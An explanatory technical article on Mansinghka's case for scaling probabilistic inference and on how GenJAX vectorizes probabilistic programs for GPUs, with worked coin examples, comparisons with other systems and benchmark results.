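# GenJAX and Vikash Mansinghka's effort to scale probabilistic inference on GPUs

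## Probabilistic inference and Mansinghka's case for scaling it

Probabilistic inference means reasoning backwards from data to whatever produced them. For example, it can be used to infer the objects in a room from a noisy depth image, or the trend and seasonal cycle behind past passenger numbers. Statisticians have had the basic mathematics since the eighteenth century, but the computation has often been impractical because the number of possible explanations grows very fast with the number of unknowns. By contrast, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large datasets, has improved for more than a decade as researchers gave it more computing power.

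Vikash Mansinghka is a principal research scientist at MIT, where he leads the Probabilistic Computing Project. According to MIT's profile *Vikash Mansinghka*, the project builds probability and randomness into the basic parts of software and hardware. Mansinghka argues that inference in explicit, readable models of the world can scale with computing power, as deep learning has. GenJAX is the project's software for running such inference on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that deep learning uses. The project published it in full in January 2026.

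### Guessing and checking with a coin

Suppose a coin with an unknown bias lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. A *generative model* describes how hidden causes produce the data. Here the hidden cause is the bias p, the coin's probability of heads. The model first picks p between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely (a "uniform prior"), and then tosses the coin ten times. The *posterior* is the probability distribution over p given the tosses. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data, which is p⁷(1 − p)³ for any particular order of 7 heads and 3 tails. The calculus is easy for a problem this small, and the posterior's average is 8/12, or about 0.67.

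For most interesting models nobody can do the calculus. *Importance sampling* gets around it by what Becker, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference*, the GenJAX paper, call "guessing" and "checking". Take three guesses at the bias and weight each by how well it explains the tosses:

| Guessed bias | p⁷(1 − p)³ | Share of the total weight |
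|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00008 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.00222 | 0.68 |

The weighted average of the three guesses is 0.63, and the exact answer is 0.67. Nine guesses spaced evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 give 0.667. A real program draws its guesses at random, so its error shrinks more slowly as guesses are added. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so halving it takes four times as many. But no row of the table depends on any other, so a chip with thousands of processors can fill in thousands of rows at once. The program has to combine the rows only at the end, when it divides by the total.

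A program can also draw its guesses from another distribution, called a proposal, that favours promising values. The weight must then be the joint probability of the guess and the data under the model, divided by the probability of the guess under the proposal. In the table, the proposal is the prior, so the prior cancels and the weight is the probability of the data given the guess.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) takes in the data, or builds up each guess, one step at a time. Each weighted guess is now called a *particle*. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the cycle for particles that are growing strings of text. The program extends every particle, updates its weight, and resamples when the weights become too uneven. With the coin there is nothing to extend, so each head multiplies a particle's weight by p and each tail multiplies it by 1 − p. After ten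 tosses the three particles have the weights in the table. Their effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 1.8, so they are roughly as useful as 1.8 equally weighted particles. Resampling draws three new particles in proportion to those weights, most likely two copies of 0.7 and one of 0.5, and makes the weights equal again. The program can't process the particles independently during resampling, because it has to compare all the weights before it can copy any particle.

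The copies contain no new values of p. *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (Saad, Patton and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a "rejuvenate" step, which revises each particle using *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC). MCMC revises a guess repeatedly. Suppose a particle has the value 0.7 and the algorithm proposes 0.6. The tosses are 0.81 times as probable under 0.6, so the algorithm accepts the move with probability 0.81. It would always accept a move from 0.5 to 0.6, because the tosses are more probable under 0.6. Over a long run, the distribution of the values visited approaches the posterior. Models with many unknowns need more sophisticated moves. Gibbs sampling redraws one unknown, or one group, from its exact distribution given the rest, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses gradients to travel further in one move. Each revision in a chain has to wait for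 the one before it, but separate chains can run in parallel.

Under mild conditions, SMC's particles converge to the true distribution as their number goes to infinity. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) reports that between a hundred and a hundred thousand are used in practice. Whether that is enough depends on the model and the moves.

A *probabilistic program* makes random choices and so defines a generative model. A few lines of code that pick p at random and then toss the coin are enough to make one. Earlier languages for such programs had an inference method built in, while *programmable inference* lets users write and combine their own inference methods. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Inference* (2018) describes doing this by splitting a problem into subproblems, choosing a tactic for each, and alternating between taking in new data and improving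 the explanation of the old data.

### The argument of 2022

Mansinghka (2022), in *Scaling Inference Mission*, a talk recorded at MIT that November, set out the case for scaling as a bet, with reasons for making it then. The reasons come to four premises:

1. Explicit world models are more data-efficient and more robust than networks trained end to end, and more open about their uncertainty.
2. Deep learning took off partly because software automated mathematics that people kept getting wrong, and probabilistic programming can do the same for inference.
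3. SMC can gain from added computation much as stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, has done.
4. Generic Monte Carlo is still too random a search, so inference algorithms must exploit the structure of the model.

Much of the evidence for explicit world models came from driving. Mansinghka showed a Tesla following a truck loaded with traffic lights, which the car's display rendered as a stream of traffic lights flying towards it. He recalled that Argo AI, a self-driving company, had closed because it could not tell how much progress more spending would bring. He contrasted these cases with children and other primates, who see well and can learn to steer a vehicle in minutes. These are good anecdotes, but he chose the driving examples from among failures, and Argo AI's closure in 2022 is weak evidence about the companies that continued. The comparison with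 children also leaves out what evolution and years of visual experience have given them before they first drive.

A better case is the one where the world changes and the model has to register the change. In the talk, a probabilistic program that had learned the pattern of airline traffic detected the collapse of early 2020 and widened its forecasts, while neural forecasting systems produced nonsense. Mansinghka (2024), in *Embodied Cognition*, a summer-school lecture, showed a simulated robot that had been told it was in the wrong room. Its model covered the robot's position and also how far to trust the sensors. As the robot drove into the corridor and the readings stopped matching the map, probability moved first to "the sensors are unreliable" and then to the simpler explanation, that the robot was somewhere else. One can see why an explicit model helps here: sensor reliability is a named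 quantity in the program, and inference can revise it. (Mansinghka also cited results in 3D vision, where his group's system was more accurate than a neural network and about eight times slower.)

Mansinghka's premise about software starts from his own mistakes. As a graduate student, he recalled, "we just knew that offline machine learning didn't work", partly because his hand-written gradient code was often buggy. Then Google's TensorFlow computed the gradients automatically. In inference, people mostly make mistakes in the ratio of probabilities used in the weights and in MCMC's acceptance rule. In the coin example, suppose the guesses come from a proposal with density 2p, which favours high values, and the programmer forgets to divide by it. The estimate then settles at 9/13, or 0.69, instead of the correct 0.67. The mistake is easy to miss because the program doesn't crash, and running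 it with a million more guesses only brings the estimate closer to 0.69. Gen, the project's platform for programmable inference, derives these ratios from the program itself.

The parallel with TensorFlow is fair for the bookkeeping but weaker for the choice of algorithm. Gradient descent, with minor variations, will train almost any neural network, but no single inference method works that broadly for generative models. Mansinghka made this point in an earlier interview, Gradient Flow's *Introducing model-based thinking into AI systems*, when he discussed Picture, his lab's language for computer vision. Picture's users write both a model and hints about how to search, because inference on such hard problems takes extra work. Automating the bookkeeping removes bugs, but users still need much of the expertise. In 2022 he put Gen's adoption at three or four university courses that taught with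 it without consulting his group.

### Does more computation help SMC as it helped gradient descent?

Stochastic gradient descent replaces the exact gradient with a noisy estimate from a small sample of the data. Mansinghka said that the noise turned out to help, that the sampling allowed new parallelism, and that, to general surprise, the method worked better on larger and deeper networks. He said SMC uses "an analog of a derivative" for probability measures and can scale in all the same ways once the code is free of bugs. The analogue is the importance weight. In measure theory, a ratio of two probability densities is a Radon–Nikodym derivative, and SMC uses noisy estimates built from such ratios.

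The parallelism carries over because particles are independent between resampling steps, but the rest of the analogy is looser. A gradient gives every parameter of a network a direction to move in, whereas a particle's weight is a single number that scores a guess already made. Deep learning's surprising result was that larger models worked better. Whether the same is true of SMC is an empirical question, because the convergence theorem holds the model fixed and lets only the number of particles grow.

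Mansinghka treated it as one. He said partners at Google were working with his group "to map this out empirically" because the answer mattered for investment in hardware and software. Google and MIT do not seem to have published such a map. Making one would require holding a model fixed, increasing the computation tenfold at a time, plotting the error, and then repeating this with larger models.

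The nearest published result is time-series work by Saad, Mansinghka and colleagues, including several researchers at Google. Each particle in their algorithm is a small symbolic expression, such as "linear trend plus periodic cycle", together with its numerical parameters. The algorithm takes in the data in batches and rejuvenates the expressions after each batch. On many real datasets, it reached a given forecasting accuracy 10 to 100 times faster than earlier MCMC and greedy search methods. On 1,428 monthly economic series, it beat nine statistical and neural baselines by more than 14% on point forecasts and more than 6% on interval forecasts, and took about as long to run as the strongest baselines.

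Those numbers are good, but they compare different algorithms and don't measure how one algorithm performs as the hardware grows. Some of the work also went into designing moves that fit the problem. A simple move replaces a random part of an expression with a new one, so to get from "linear" to "linear plus periodic" it has to rebuild the whole expression and discard the slope it has already learned. Saad and colleagues added a move that detaches the learned piece and reattaches it inside a larger expression. This supports the case for exploiting structure more than the case for adding computation.

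### Why brute force is not enough

Mansinghka said that generic SMC explained how inference "could scale at all", but that it was still "far too random" a search to be how perception works. A brain cannot run such methods for years until they succeed, as a company like Google might.

Suppose an algorithm tries to infer the biases of twenty coins by guessing uniformly at random. A guess lands within 0.1 of one coin's true bias about one time in five. A guess at all twenty biases at once lands that close on every one of them about once in 95 trillion tries, and no GPU is fast enough to make this kind of search practical. But each coin's tosses depend only on that coin's bias, so an algorithm can instead solve twenty one-coin problems, with twenty times the computation needed for one. Few real models divide into such independent parts, which is why Mansinghka spoke of programs that analyse the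 structure of a model, break the inference problem into small pieces, solve them and combine the results.

Mansinghka said early measurements suggested that such algorithms could be "thousands of times cheaper" than machine learning or other generic techniques, but he named no benchmark. Saad and colleagues published a speedup of one or two orders of magnitude, in a single domain, over other searches through the same family of models. That result is consistent with Mansinghka's claim about machine learning but falls far short of establishing it. Work on automating the analysis has continued under Mansinghka's supervision. Ghavami's MIT thesis, *GPU-accelerated Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs*, describes a compiler that turns a program with discrete unknowns into a graph of the dependencies between quantities, then uses the graph to speed up both exact elimination of variables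 and Gibbs sampling.

### Bengio's alternative: train a network to do the inference

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his student Edward Hu accept much of this but draw a different conclusion. In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, they call for a world model that is compact and modular, represents uncertainty accurately, and is separate from the machinery that uses it to answer questions. They argue that combining the two is a weakness of large language models. Go, for example, has few rules, so a good model of the game is small, but playing at champion level takes a very large network. They conclude that the world model should be small and the inference machinery large, because "the larger the model, the better the approximation".

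For inference they propose "amortization". In the coin example, one could simulate a million coins of known bias, toss each ten times, and train a network to recover the posterior from the tosses. The trained network could then give the posterior for 7 heads in 10 tosses in a single pass. The computationally intensive search happens once, during training, and the generative model can supply as many training examples as the available compute allows, so even a huge network need not overfit. They compare searching afresh for every question, as MCMC does, to going without school and working out each answer from nothing, and say it "won't scale to hard problems".

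The analogy with gradient descent is weak here because the computation used to train a network helps answer every later question, while the computation used to run particles mostly helps answer the current one.

Mansinghka does not seem to have answered Bengio and Hu directly. He came closest in the 2024 lecture, where he addressed the complaint that inference is slow by telling students they would see real-time methods much faster than the MCMC they might have learned. He also argued that a transformer, the network design behind language models, does a worst-case amount of computation by connecting everything to everything, while an inference program can monitor its own weights and compute more only where the model fits badly. That contrast has weakened since August 2024 because reasoning models now take more steps on harder questions, though each step still requires the fixed amount of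 computation.

In the same lecture, Mansinghka answered the "bitter lesson", the argument that general methods that rely on computation eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in. He said that built-in knowledge hurts when it is false, but that the world does contain solid objects with surfaces. He therefore builds little more than that into his models and spreads the prior probability very widely over the rest. This is a reasonable answer to people who object to explicit world models, but Bengio and Hu do not object to them. Their question is how to do the inference, which his answer does not address.

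Both sides agree that undirected search is hopeless on hard problems, but they disagree about what should direct it. The two approaches are also easy to combine. A trained network can propose answers, and importance weights can correct its errors, provided the network gives every plausible answer some probability. Amortization looks best when many similar questions arise under a stable model. When the model keeps changing, as when new objects enter a scene, a network trained on the old model may need retraining, while a sampler can start on the new one immediately.

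### The project's roadmap

ProbComp's undated statement *Probabilistic Computation Project* (a laboratory at Japan's National Institute of Informatics hosts a copy) announces "an analogous scaling roadmap for probabilistic programming", modeled on the growth of neural networks. AI engineers would write part of the code for such systems, and the rest would come from data and natural language. The statement says programs on the project's platforms are about a twentieth as long as expert handwritten code and run at least as fast. It also says MIT's experimental stochastic hardware is 100 to 10,000 times more power-efficient on this kind of work. It goes on to propose learning in real time on tens of watts, and "an alternative shot-on-goal for AGI". The AGI goal is a hope, which the statement doesn't support with measurements.

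ProbComp says that deep learning platforms suit fitting parameters but do not support the mixtures of neural networks, SMC, MCMC and symbolic programming that large-scale inference of a model's structure requires. Taken literally, that claim no longer holds, because GenJAX runs SMC and MCMC on JAX, Google's array computation library, which is itself a deep learning platform. At least part of what was missing was a layer of software on top of the platform.

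Part of the complaint still holds. Rojas Collins wrote in *Probabilistic Programming over Heterogeneous Language and Hardware Targets*, a September 2025 thesis that Mansinghka advised, that existing platforms still make users choose between the modelling flexibility of Gen.jl, the project's older system for ordinary processors, and the speed of GenJAX. This matters to the overall argument because algorithms that exploit structure tend to branch and adapt, while GPUs work best when they do the same thing to thousands of items at once.

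Since then Mansinghka has made the case mostly through joint technical work. Becker, Mansinghka and colleagues write that inference "scales by increasing the number of likelihood evaluations", SMC particles or MCMC chains. This statement is narrower than the 2022 one because it does not claim that larger models work better. Loula Guimarães de Campos's 2025 thesis, *Scaling Bayesian inference for generative models via probabilistic programming*, which Mansinghka co-advised, reports models of tabular data that scale to hundreds of millions of rows on GPUs. Mansinghka's conference profile, *Vikash Mansinghka*, lists four papers at a 2026 workshop on languages for inference, including a design for massively parallel Gibbs sampling that relies on program analysis.

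Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist and close collaborator of Mansinghka's, makes the broadest recent version of the argument in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026). He proposes to start from rational world models written as probabilistic programs and to use language models to translate between those programs and ordinary speech. He expects that within two years, thanks to GPUs and AI coding tools, Bayesian models that once took weeks to program and ran very slowly will take a day or less to program and run almost instantly. He writes that the approach is not "nearly as far along as the industry scaling route" and that its key pieces so far exist only in small prototypes.

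## How GenJAX turns probabilistic programs into GPU code

GenJAX grew out of the project's earlier platform, Gen. Marco Cusumano-Towner created the original version, Gen.jl, at MIT and described it in 2019 with Feras Saad, Alexander Lew and Mansinghka. Gen.jl runs in Julia, a general-purpose programming language. According to MIT's *New AI programming language goes beyond deep learning*, Gen.jl adds several modelling languages to Julia, each suited to a different type of model.

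The project then tried to move the design onto deep learning software. Ecosyste.ms' *GenTorch* lists a C++ version built on the PyTorch library, with code dating from November 2021 to February 2022. That version remained unfinished, and its developers had tested it only on ordinary processors. The Python version, GenJAX, lasted longer. Its repository dates from about 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *genjax*.

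In 2024 McCoy Becker, Lew and others extended the approach to *variational inference*, which adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution until it is close to the posterior. Users can write their own measure of closeness and choose how the program estimates its gradient. In an example from GenJAX's *The Generative Cookbook*, changing the name of one distribution switches the gradient estimator and makes training much less noisy. Becker and colleagues then worked on vectorization, and presented that work on 16 January 2026 at POPL, a programming languages conference.

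Gen's home page still offers Gen.jl, the Julia version, and recommends it for models with random structure, where the number of unknowns can vary from run to run.

GenJAX comes in two versions. The research version accompanies the POPL paper, and *GenJAX* (2025) archives its code as version 1.0.13. The community version is a separate package with lower version numbers. Its maintainers recommend it for stability and warn that the research version may change sporadically. piwheels' *genjax* dates the community version's release 0.10.3 to March 2025, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of genjax* lists nothing newer, so the community version is stable partly because it has not changed. The compiler described below is part of the research version.

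### Traces and the four operations

A GenJAX user writes a model as a Python function, marks it with `@gen`, and names every random choice. For example, `normal(0, 1) @ "a"` draws a number from the standard normal distribution and names it "a". A *trace* records every named random choice in one run, along with the function's inputs and result. The names let GenJAX match the values a proposal generates to the model's unknowns, even if the two programs make their random choices in different orders.

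Becker and colleagues build inference algorithms from four operations on these functions. The table shows each operation applied to the coin from the previous section, with a uniform prior and 7 heads in 10 tosses.

| Operation | What it does | Coin example |
|---|---|---|
| `simulate` | Runs the program freely and returns a trace with its probability density | Picks a bias, then tosses the coin ten times |
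| `assess` | Takes a value for every random choice and returns their joint density | A bias of 0.7 with the observed tosses gives 0.00222 |
| `generate` | Fixes some choices to the data, draws the others, and returns a trace with an importance weight | Fixes the tosses; if it draws 0.7, the weight is 0.00222 |
| `update` | Changes choices in an existing trace and returns the new trace with the ratio of new density to old | Changing 0.7 to 0.6 gives 0.81 |

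GenJAX works with the logarithms of these numbers because the product of thousands of small densities would be too small for a computer to store. The last two rows supply the importance weight and the ratio for MCMC's acceptance rule, so the user never writes a formula for either.

### A program that fits a curve

The paper's running example fits a quadratic curve to noisy data points. The program has three parts:

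- `polynomial` draws three coefficients, named "a", "b" and "c", from standard normal distributions.
- `point` takes one value of x and the coefficients, computes a + bx + cx², adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and names the result "obs".
- `npoint_curve` calls `polynomial` once, under the name "curve", and then applies `point` to a whole array of x values, under the name "ys".

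The last part uses *vmap*, a JAX operation that turns a function on one input into a function on an array of inputs. *Efficiently Vectorized MCMC on Modern Accelerators* (2025) explains that vmap replaces every instruction with one that handles a whole batch. For example, a dot product becomes a matrix-vector multiplication. The result usually runs as fast as code batched by hand.

Suppose a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4. At x = 0.5 the curve has height 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. An ordinary Python loop would run the calculation three times to handle x = 0, 0.5 and 1. With vmap, a single instruction squares all three values to give 0, 0.25 and 1, another multiplies them all by 4, and so on until the program has the heights 1, 3 and 7. Only x varies, so the program applies vmap over x and uses the same coefficients for every point. Randomness complicates this because the noise must differ from point to point.

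The second use of vmap is in inference. A one-particle importance sampler guesses a set of coefficients with `simulate` and computes the weight from the densities that `simulate` and `assess` return. Applying vmap to that whole function gives a sampler with N particles, and changing N changes only the sizes of the arrays. (The listing printed in the paper leaves the guessed coefficients out of the call to `assess`, so it is better read as a sketch than copied.)

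The two uses can be nested. Suppose the model has five data points and the user runs it three times in parallel:

| Field of the trace | One run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|
| "a", "b" and "c" | one number each | an array of 3 each |
| "obs" | an array of 5 | an array of 3 by 5 |
| log density | one number | an array of 3 |

GenJAX returns one trace whose fields are arrays, a layout called a "struct of arrays", instead of a list of three traces. This suits a GPU because all the values of "a" sit together in memory, and one instruction can process them all. The user can still look up "a" by name and get every particle's value at once.

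### From Python to the GPU

Python is too slow and too flexible to run directly on a GPU. Each time the program reaches a named random choice, Python has to determine which operation is running and what it should do. `simulate` draws a value and stores it in a dictionary, while `assess` looks up an existing value and adds its log density to a running total. If this happened on every run, the bookkeeping could take longer than the arithmetic.

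GenJAX therefore does the bookkeeping once, before the real computation starts. It compiles a program in four steps.

1. **Record the arithmetic.** JAX runs the Python function with placeholders in place of numbers and writes down the array instructions that result. (JAX's developers call this "tracing", which has nothing to do with the traces defined above.) The dictionaries and the choice of operation have done their work by then, and none of them remain in the recording. GenJAX keeps the layout of the trace separately, as a template with gaps for the numbers.
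2. **Vectorize.** vmap converts each recorded instruction to its batched form.
3. **Add random seeds.** GenJAX replaces each instruction to sample with a call to JAX's random number generator.
4. **Compile and run.** XLA, the compiler behind JAX, turns the result into GPU code. GenJAX then puts the computed arrays into the gaps in the template, and the user gets back an ordinary trace.

For `simulate` on a single data point, the paper's recording contains four instructions that sample, five that do arithmetic, four that compute log densities and one that adds those densities up. The template has six gaps, for the three coefficients, the observation, the log density and the return value.

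The recording works because GenJAX adds an instruction to JAX that means "draw a sample from this distribution". Standard JAX generates random numbers with an ordinary function that takes a seed, which JAX calls a *key*, and always returns the same number for the same key. GenJAX's guide illustrates the difference with a small program that draws one number from a normal distribution and exponentiates it. Before vmap, the recording contains an instruction to draw one number. After vmap with a batch size of ten, the same instruction draws an array of ten numbers, and the recording does not yet contain a key.

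If the steps came in the opposite order, vmap would copy a program that already contained a fixed key. With a thousand copies, the generator would return the same number, say 0.31, for every one. In the curve program, all five points would receive identical noise, so the simulated data would lie exactly on a parabola shifted upwards by a constant. In importance sampling, all thousand particles would be the same guess. The mistake would not show up in the effective sample size, because identical guesses have equal weights, and the formula then gives 1,000.

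JAX programmers normally avoid this by splitting one key into many and mapping over the keys as well. The example in GenJAX's community documentation splits a key into 50 before running 50 trials. This works, but the programmer has to remember to do it. In the research version, the size of each batch of samples is known by the time GenJAX introduces the keys, so GenJAX splits them to match.

### What the correctness theorem guarantees

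Becker and colleagues prove that vectorizing a program in this way preserves its meaning. For a function without randomness, the vectorized version returns the same results as separate calls. For a function that makes random choices, it returns independent samples, each from the original function's distribution for that input. The samples would not be independent if the steps were done in the wrong order. The guarantee also holds for the traces and return values of models.

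The proof is by induction on the structure of the program. It shows that vmap vectorizes each basic instruction correctly, and that combining correctly vectorized pieces gives a correctly vectorized program.

A corollary shows how to run inference operations on a model that contains `vmap`. Suppose `assess`, applied to two data points in parallel, returns densities of 0.5 and 0.2. The points are independent once the coefficients are known, so the density of the pair is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. GenJAX can vectorize the operation for a single point and multiply the resulting densities. It does the same for `simulate`. The compiler therefore needs no special machinery for vectorized models, because it can mostly reuse the machinery for vectorized inference.

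The multiplication applies to data points within one run. Each particle is a different explanation of the same data, so the particles' densities must stay separate. The table above therefore has one log density for each of the three runs, and each covers all five points.

The theorem is useful because errors in this kind of code are hard to see, but it applies only to a small mathematical language that captures the main ideas of GenJAX. That language assumes exact real numbers and truly random samples, while the Python implementation has to approximate both and includes features that the formal language lacks. The theorem also does not guarantee that an inference algorithm works well, since correctly vectorized particles can all be poor guesses.

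### The price of branches and loops

Many models make a random choice and then branch on the result. For example, a model might treat each measurement as either normal or faulty and describe the two cases differently. GenJAX supports this with an operation called `cond`, which computes both branches for every item and keeps the result from the branch that the random choice selected.

Computing both branches is wasteful when one takes much more computation than the other. Suppose 99% of items need a calculation that takes 1 unit of work, and the other 1% need one that takes 100 units. An ordinary processor that follows only the chosen branch does about 2 units of work per item on average, while GenJAX does 101. The GPU may still finish sooner because it handles thousands of items at once, but that has to make up for doing about fifty times as much work. The restriction comes from JAX, which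 converts its true branching instruction to "compute both and select" whenever vmap is applied.

When the two branches contain different named choices, GenJAX fills the missing trace entries with NaN, the standard marker for an undefined number, so that every item's trace has the same shape. This is one of the implementation's features that the proof does not cover, because the formal language requires both branches to have the same names.

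The length of a loop must be fixed before compilation, because XLA requires the shape of every array in advance. A program that tosses a coin until it lands heads might record two tosses in one run and seven in another, so its traces would have different shapes. The usual workaround is to set a maximum number of steps and ignore the ones that aren't needed. With a fair coin, a limit of 20 tosses would be too short only about once in a million runs. The community version has an operation for this, `masked_iterate`, which takes a list of true and false values marking which steps should count towards the density.

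A maximum is harder to choose for models that build structures of unknown size, such as the symbolic expressions in Saad and colleagues' time-series work, which inference has to add parts to and remove parts from. In GenJAX, a programmer would probably have to reserve space in every particle for the largest expression allowed, even if much of it went unused. Gen.jl doesn't require this, which is a good reason to keep it.

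A smaller restriction affects programs that use GenJAX's tools for estimating gradients of random quantities. According to GenJAX's guide, vmap does not yet work reliably inside these programs because some of the estimators have no batched form.

### Comparison with NumPyro, Pyro and Augur

NumPyro ran probabilistic programs on JAX before GenJAX did. *Composable Effects for Flexible and Accelerated Probabilistic Programming in NumPyro* (Phan, Pradhan and Jankowiak, 2019) introduced it as a JAX version of Pyro, a probabilistic programming language built on PyTorch. Like GenJAX, NumPyro intercepts named random choices and lets JAX compile away the bookkeeping. Its users could already apply vmap to a whole program to draw many samples from the prior, make predictions or compute likelihoods in parallel.

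GenJAX differs from NumPyro partly in how it handles randomness. NumPyro splits random keys as the model runs, so a user who wants parallel runs supplies a batch of keys and maps over them. GenJAX keeps sampling as an instruction until vectorization has finished.

GenJAX and Pyro also differ in how a model describes repeated data. Pyro has a construct called `plate`, which changes the meaning of the array operations inside it. A GenJAX user writes the code for one data point and applies `vmap`, and can then apply `vmap` again to the inference algorithm around it. Becker and colleagues also say that Pyro and NumPyro have no built-in operation for random branches, so users write both branches into the model and mask out the one they don't want. GenJAX's `cond` does roughly the same thing automatically, and the GPU does the same amount of work. But each branch must be a valid GenJAX model, which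 allows less freedom than Pyro's modelling language.

The systems also differ in how much work they require of the user. Phan and colleagues put most of their effort into the No-U-Turn Sampler, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that tunes itself and works on many models without special design. The standard version is recursive, which JAX could not compile, so they rewrote it as a loop. A NumPyro user whose model suits this sampler may never need to write an inference algorithm. GenJAX is more useful when no standard sampler works well and the user knows enough about the problem to build a better one.

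In both systems, the user has to decide where to apply vmap, but a much earlier system found the parallelism itself. *Augur* (Tristan, Huang and colleagues, 2013) described a compiler that turned Bayesian networks, which are models written as a set of dependencies between quantities, into code for Nvidia GPUs. The compiler represented the model as a formula, which it rewrote to find quantities it could sample at the same time. In a model of the topics in a collection of documents, for example, it detected that each document's mix of topics is independent of the others once every word has been assigned a topic. It compiled the model after the size of the dataset was known, so it could choose to process thousands of documents in parallel instead of a handful of topics.

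Augur's users had less control over inference. They chose from three built-in forms of MCMC, and anyone who wanted a different algorithm had to add it to the compiler. GenJAX's users can write a new algorithm in ordinary Python, but unlike Augur's users, they must find the independent parts of the model themselves.

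## What parallel hardware speeds up and where it stops helping

A probabilistic program may run quickly because its software adds little running time compared with hand-written code, because the hardware does many calculations at once, or because the algorithm needs few calculations to reach a good answer. Tests of GenJAX often mix these causes. The distinction matters for the argument about scaling because cutting software overhead can at most match the speed of hand-written code, while hardware and algorithms can keep improving.

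### The cost of GenJAX's own machinery

The simplest test again uses a coin of unknown bias, this time with 50 observed tosses and 2,000 guesses. Becker and colleagues timed importance sampling in hand-written JAX (0.105 milliseconds), GenJAX (0.106) and NumPyro (0.151). All three recovered the correct posterior. The gap between GenJAX and hand-written JAX is smaller than the measurement error, as expected if the compiler removes the bookkeeping before the program runs.

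A second test fitted the quadratic curve from the previous section, using six systems and between 1,000 and 10,000 particles. GenJAX and hand-written JAX finished within about 20% of each other, and NumPyro took up to 3 times as long. Pyro and hand-written PyTorch took 11 to 26 times as long as the fastest system. The hand-written PyTorch code used no probabilistic language, so much of that gap must come from PyTorch itself, which normally sends operations to the GPU one by one instead of compiling them together.

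Gen.jl was 555 times slower with 1,000 particles and 8,091 times slower with 10,000. These figures are a poor comparison of the two languages because Gen.jl almost certainly ran on an ordinary processor (CPU). The benchmark instructions in GenJAX's repository include GPU settings for the JAX systems, Pyro and PyTorch but none for Gen.jl. The gap also grew roughly in proportion to the number of particles, as happens when one program processes them one at a time and the other processes them together. When the same six systems ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, where each step depends on the one before, none took more than 48 times as long as the fastest. Most of the 8,091-fold gap therefore comes from parallelism.

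### Adding particles until the GPU is full

On the curve problem, Becker and colleagues raised the number of particles from a hundred towards a million. The running time stayed nearly flat, at a fraction of a millisecond, until the GPU had no idle processors left, and then it rose. Eventually the GPU ran out of memory.

Until the GPU is full, adding particles improves accuracy and takes almost no extra time. Going from 100 particles to 100,000 cuts the typical error by a factor of about 32. Once the GPU is full, the running time grows with the number of particles.

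Becker and colleagues tracked accuracy using the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the data averaged over every explanation the model allows. Importance sampling estimates it as the average weight. For the coin with 7 heads in 10 tosses, the three guesses in the first section's table have an average weight of 0.0011, while the exact answer is 1/1320, or 0.00076. On the curve problem, the estimate stabilized well before the memory ran out, so the last particles improved it very little.

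These short running times exclude compilation. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Divide-Conquer-Combine Inference on Modern Hardware*, by Böck and Cito of TU Wien, includes it. The paper tests their own JAX-based system, Upix, on machines with up to 8 GPUs and 64 CPU cores. For large jobs, running time roughly doubled with twice as many MCMC chains and roughly halved with twice as many devices. But GPU programs took longer to compile, so GPUs beat CPUs only above 65,536 MCMC chains or 4,096 SMC particles. The longer compilation is a serious drawback for an analyst who asks one question of one model, but it hardly matters for a robot that compiles a program once and runs it all day.

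Böck and Cito used up to a million chains of only 256 steps each, and the error kept falling as they added chains. This works if 256 steps are enough for a chain to reach the posterior, but extra chains don't help if each one needs 10,000 steps. How short the chains can safely be remains an open question.

Parallel hardware can also help more by running several optimizations at once than by making the gradient estimates in one run more precise. In a test of variational inference, Böck and Cito compared one run that used 64 samples per gradient estimate with eight separate runs that used 8 per estimate. The best of the eight found a better fit than the single run, because a more precise gradient only takes a run more directly to the nearest local optimum, which may be a poor one.

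Memory imposes a harder limit. Böck and Cito tried to infer how many balls are in an urn from ten noisy observations of their colours, using an exact method whose tables grow exponentially with the number of balls. GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory failed at 22 balls, and one with 80 gigabytes failed at 23. The CPU was still faster at those sizes.

### Running the Game of Life backwards

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Running the rules forwards is easy. Becker and colleagues tried to reverse them by searching for a board of 1,024 by 1,024 cells that would turn into a given picture one step later. There are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible boards, far too many to try them all.

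The model gives each observed cell a small chance of being wrong. A board that reproduces most of the picture therefore has a higher probability than one that reproduces little of it, so the algorithm can improve a poor board gradually. It redraws the cells by Gibbs sampling. Each cell affects only itself and its eight neighbours at the next step, so cells three or more squares apart never affect the same cell and can be redrawn at the same time. The board divides into nine interleaved groups of such cells, and a GPU can redraw all of the more than 100,000 cells in a group at once.

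GenJAX completed 500 sweeps of the board in about 2.8 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop GPU. Running the inferred board forward one step reproduced about 93% of the picture's cells. That figure is hard to judge without a baseline, since an empty board would score 80% if 80% of the picture's cells were dead. A perfect score may also be impossible, because some boards have no predecessor.

The speed results are easier to interpret, because the same program ran on both kinds of chip:

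| Board | Cells | GPU's speed relative to the CPU |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 1.5× |
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 3.5× |
| 128 × 128 | 16,384 | 8× |
| 256 × 256 | 65,536 | 12× |
| 512 × 512 | 262,144 | 17× |

Most of the GPU is idle on the smallest board. The GPU's advantage grows with the size of the board, but the last fourfold increase in cells raises that advantage by less than 50%.

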